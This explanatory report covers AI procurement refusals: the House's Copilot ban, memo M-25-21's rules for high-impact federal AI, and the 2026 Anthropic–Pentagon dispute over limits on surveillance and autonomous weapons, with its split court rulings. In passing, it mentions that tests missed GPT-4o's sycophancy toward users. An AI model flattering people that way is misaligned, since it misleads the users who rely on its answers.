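Public consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register certain transfers of the listed technologies before exporting them. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed this step within a week of the announcement, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes the account's claim that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The ministry had described the interim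 step as registration, not permission, but if the account described it correctly, registering an export already works much like filing a chatbot.

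## Customers that refuse a capability, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer can refuse an AI service for almost any reason, but only for its own organisation, whereas China's regulator can keep a service out of the whole country. Suppliers can also refuse to allow some uses of a model they sell. In 2026, such a refusal led to a court fight between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

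### The House of Representatives and Copilot

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Catherine Szpindor, the House's chief administrative officer, declared Copilot "unauthorized for House use" in guidance that Axios obtained. The House's cybersecurity office thought Copilot might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. For example, a staffer who asked Copilot to summarise a constituent's letter about her immigration case might send the letter to computers outside the House's control. Under the guidance, the House would remove Copilot from all its Windows devices and block it.

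She refused only the commercial version of Copilot. Microsoft was preparing a more secure version for government customers. Within days of the ban, she told staff that the House would review that version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024).

The House lifted its refusal about 18 months later, in September 2025, when the Speaker, Mike Johnson, announced a one-year pilot with up to 6,000 licences. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that members and staff would get a chatbot with "heightened legal and data protections". A limited number of people in each office would also get a version that can connect to their email and files. Technical staff had been testing the products since June. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) adds that the House had by then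 spent more than two years reviewing AI tools and had tried ChatGPT with dozens of offices.

This refusal was unusually clear because a named official gave a specific reason, and the supplier could do something about it. Szpindor published no evidence that Copilot had leaked anything, but a buyer needs less proof than a regulator because a mistaken ban deprives only its own staff of a useful tool. The announcement did not describe the new protections, so it is harder to tell how well Microsoft dealt with the problem. Price may also have helped, since AI companies were offering their products to the government for $1 and Johnson's office was discussing that price with Microsoft.

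### What federal agencies must do before they use AI

Szpindor could largely set her own rules, but agencies in the executive branch have to follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In it, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies to adopt AI faster but to take precautions with "high-impact" uses.

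A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that this covers a long list of uses, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, deciding who gets benefits, and hiring or firing federal employees. Before an agency starts a high-impact use:

1. It tests the AI in a way that reflects real use. If it can't inspect the model, it can send questions to the service and study the answers.
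2. It writes an impact assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and records any concerns.
4. The official who accepts the risk reads those comments and signs.

The agency must also train the operators, monitor the system, and give people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

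Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags likely fraud. If caseworkers stop payments mainly because of a flag, the use is high-impact, even though a person makes the final decision. If a flag only moves a file up the queue for a full review, an official could argue that the use isn't high-impact. The official would have to make that argument in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who could disagree.

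The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to Vought's office within 30 days and reconfirm it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt from the requirements if the officer certifies them.

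Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these rules. An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not comply, and must stop using the AI if it can't properly reduce the risk. This is a good default because an unassessed system is supposed to be turned off unless a particular person signs for it.

The weakness is that the chief AI officer, who decides on waivers, is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so wants the systems to succeed. The independent reviewer also works for the agency, and can criticise a system but not stop it.

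Agencies have to publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, or state that they have none. They also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. But the memorandum does not require them to list uses they halted or decided against, so the public can count waivers more easily than refusals. Many agencies stopped using Claude in early 2026 because President Trump ordered them to, not because it had failed an assessment.

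The rules do not cover AI in national security systems, such as those that direct military forces or form part of a weapon. Intelligence agencies also do not have to follow the high-impact requirements. Other policies apply in these cases, including a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons.

### Whether those who bear the consequences should decide

M-25-21 leaves most decisions about an AI system to the agency that uses it. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organization using a system should generally make these decisions. In one of Wang's examples, an agent is about to send a sensitive document to an outside law firm. The developer may know how often its model makes mistakes, but only the company using the agent knows whether it has approved that firm, whether the account is corporate or personal, and who needs to agree. The company will also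 have to explain itself to clients and regulators if something goes wrong.

Wang therefore gives the deployer the final say over particular actions. Wang lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because the developer sees the evidence of catastrophic risk first. If an action raises both kinds of concern, Wang wants both the deployer and the developer to have control.

The division is sensible for ordinary office work, though the evidence for it is thin. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. That is a real problem, but companies could solve it either by taking on less liability or by gaining more control. Wang also compares the two approaches on six criteria, and deployer control does better on five. Wang chose the criteria and assigned the scores, and acknowledges a possible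 bias because the paper favours a system for recording deployers' approvals to which Wang has close ties.

The argument is weaker when the customer can't see the danger. A hospital could test a model on thousands of past cases and still miss a fault that appears only in rare ones. Wang proposes that developers disclose more and warn their customers, who would still make the decision. This works only if the developer knows about the fault and reports it. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and Wang cites a Stanford index on which developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. A hospital can't meaningfully accept a risk that nobody has told it about, so a developer that discovers a serious flaw should be able to restrict the model even if some customers would rather keep using it.

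Wang also tends to treat the deployer and the "consequence-bearer" as the same party, but they are often different. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage may pay a fine, but the applicant loses the house. If an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target, it kills people who were not customers.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people affected by surveillance and autonomous weapons their own veto. Communities under surveillance would have binding votes in the bodies that govern it, and people in regions where armies use autonomous weapons would help design the rules for those weapons. The veto would apply only above thresholds set beforehand, and others could appeal against it.

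Their mathematical model adds little support for the proposal. They assume that responsibility shrinks along a chain of n organisations, so that the share anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each organisation coordinates with the others. With their default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. A veto raises it to 100%, but only because they define it that way. The proposal is plausible for domestic surveillance, where the people affected are often citizens with a claim on their own government, but an army seems very unlikely to give a veto over its weapons to people in a country it is fighting.

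### The two uses that Anthropic would not permit

If the people at risk have no veto, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few outside limits on what a deployer does. Anthropic tried to keep such a limit when it sold Claude to the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the history of the dispute in detail, mostly from facts that neither side contested.

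American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

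Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems. It depended on the Pentagon to honor the limits, and had roughly as little control as a developer that has published its model's weights.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company said that AI made possible practices that existing law was not written to address. Someone's purchases, movements and online posts reveal fairly little separately, but a model could combine them into a profile of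 almost anybody. The objection about weapons would no longer apply if models became reliable enough, while the objection about surveillance would grow stronger as they improved.

In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

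### The supply-chain designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude even for non-military work such as writing advertisements.

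The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws that Congress wrote to protect government systems from sabotage and hidden faults in the products the government buys. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim because Anthropic had no access to models already in use. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build a fault into a future version.

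On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts with different answers

Challenges under each law go to a different court. A company designated under the 2018 act can go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed there and in California on 9 March.

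| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The government won, 2–1 |
| View of the risk | The Pentagon had no articulable reason to suspect sabotage | The Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk |

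In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the procurement law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had openly disagreed about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusation beforehand. Hegseth had not explained, as the law requires, which milder measures he had considered. His department's rules also called for the under secretary for intelligence, not the official negotiating the contract, to assess the risk.

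The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

Lin thought the government's own conduct showed it was not really afraid of Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before declaring it a danger. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos Preview, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The point about Mythos is weaker than it looks, because a government can sensibly want a model for finding software flaws and still distrust it inside a weapon. It is much harder to explain why Michael was close to signing a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

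The Washington court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

*U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their finding of "ample support" for the label. Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and that Hegseth had not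 violated the 2018 act or the Constitution. The majority had to find only that Hegseth could reasonably worry about sabotage by Anthropic, not that Anthropic would commit it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Krumins and Ligon (2026) write in their case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that she thought Anthropic "did fall" within the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. They almost certainly meant "did not", since thinking that it did would have been a reason to join the majority.

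The courts disagreed partly because the 2018 act covers sabotage by any person, while the procurement law covers only sabotage by an adversary. But they also disagreed about the Constitution, even though they were considering largely the same events. Lin's reading of the evidence seems better, because Michael explicitly counted the company's public statements against it in his memo. The majority's caution is still understandable, because judges are poorly placed to predict whether a supplier will become unreliable during a war.

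For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its non-military business with contractors. Neither result is final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Axios expected the government to appeal in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government had already appealed against an earlier, temporary order by Lin, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. A second appeals court may therefore have to choose between the readings.

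### Refusing to buy, to switch on and to supply

Both sides accused the other of overreaching, partly because they treated several different decisions as one:

| Decision | Example | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy | The Pentagon could have replaced Claude with another company's model | The buyer |
| Refusing to switch on | The House blocked Copilot on its computers | The buyer's staff |
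| Refusing to supply for a use | Anthropic excluded two military uses | The buyer, for those uses only |
| Forbidding others to buy | Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic | People outside the dispute |

Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer said a government dissatisfied with a model can simply not buy it. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the Pentagon chose a rarely used law over the ordinary ways of ending a contract. The government replied that ordinary methods would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. Lin answered that existing rules can restrict subcontractors too, and that Michael's memo had never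 raised the problem.

A customer also needs to be able to leave a capability switched off, because suppliers increasingly add AI to software that people already own. The House, for example, could hardly have given up Windows to avoid Copilot.

Hegseth's ban on contractors went further than any of these refusals because it took the choice away from companies that had no dispute with Anthropic. The June export order similarly cut off customers around the world over a dispute between the government and one supplier.

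### Whether a supplier may keep a veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that people who answer to the public should make military decisions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off the money for a war, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's management. If the law permits an operation and a company's terms forbid it, the company has in effect overruled the legislature. The practical problem is just as serious, because a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask a lawyer what a software licence allows, and a military with ten AI suppliers might have to plan around ten sets of rules. Wang's argument supports the Pentagon here, since the deployer knows the situation and has to answer for the result.

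Anthropic's best argument is that it was setting a condition of sale. Companies can generally refuse to sell a product for a purpose they object to. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of its medicines to stop prisons from using them in executions, although executions were legal in many states. Anthropic also knew its model's weaknesses better than the buyer did, and a manufacturer that believes its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it as a weapon. The Pentagon knew about both limits, had worked under them for as long as it had used Claude, and had given the company a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force.

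Lin found that Anthropic could neither see nor stop operations, so on those facts it had no veto over them. But in a disputed account of a December 2025 meeting, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have made matters worse by bringing Anthropic into military decisions that a fixed ban would keep it out of. If Michael's account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse that arrangement, though not to call the company a saboteur.

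Anthropic's two limits also deserve different amounts of deference. Its engineers are experts on whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, but they have no special authority on whether surveillance law is adequate, which is a question for Congress and the courts. Anthropic can still decline to help with surveillance it considers wrong, just as a person can refuse a job, but its technical knowledge gives the government less reason to defer to it on this limit than on the other.

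OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". Any company that wants the Pentagon's business now faces Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, so a supplier with similar objections will probably have to drop them or lose the contract. Congress could prohibit either use, and the prohibition would apply to whichever model the Pentagon bought.
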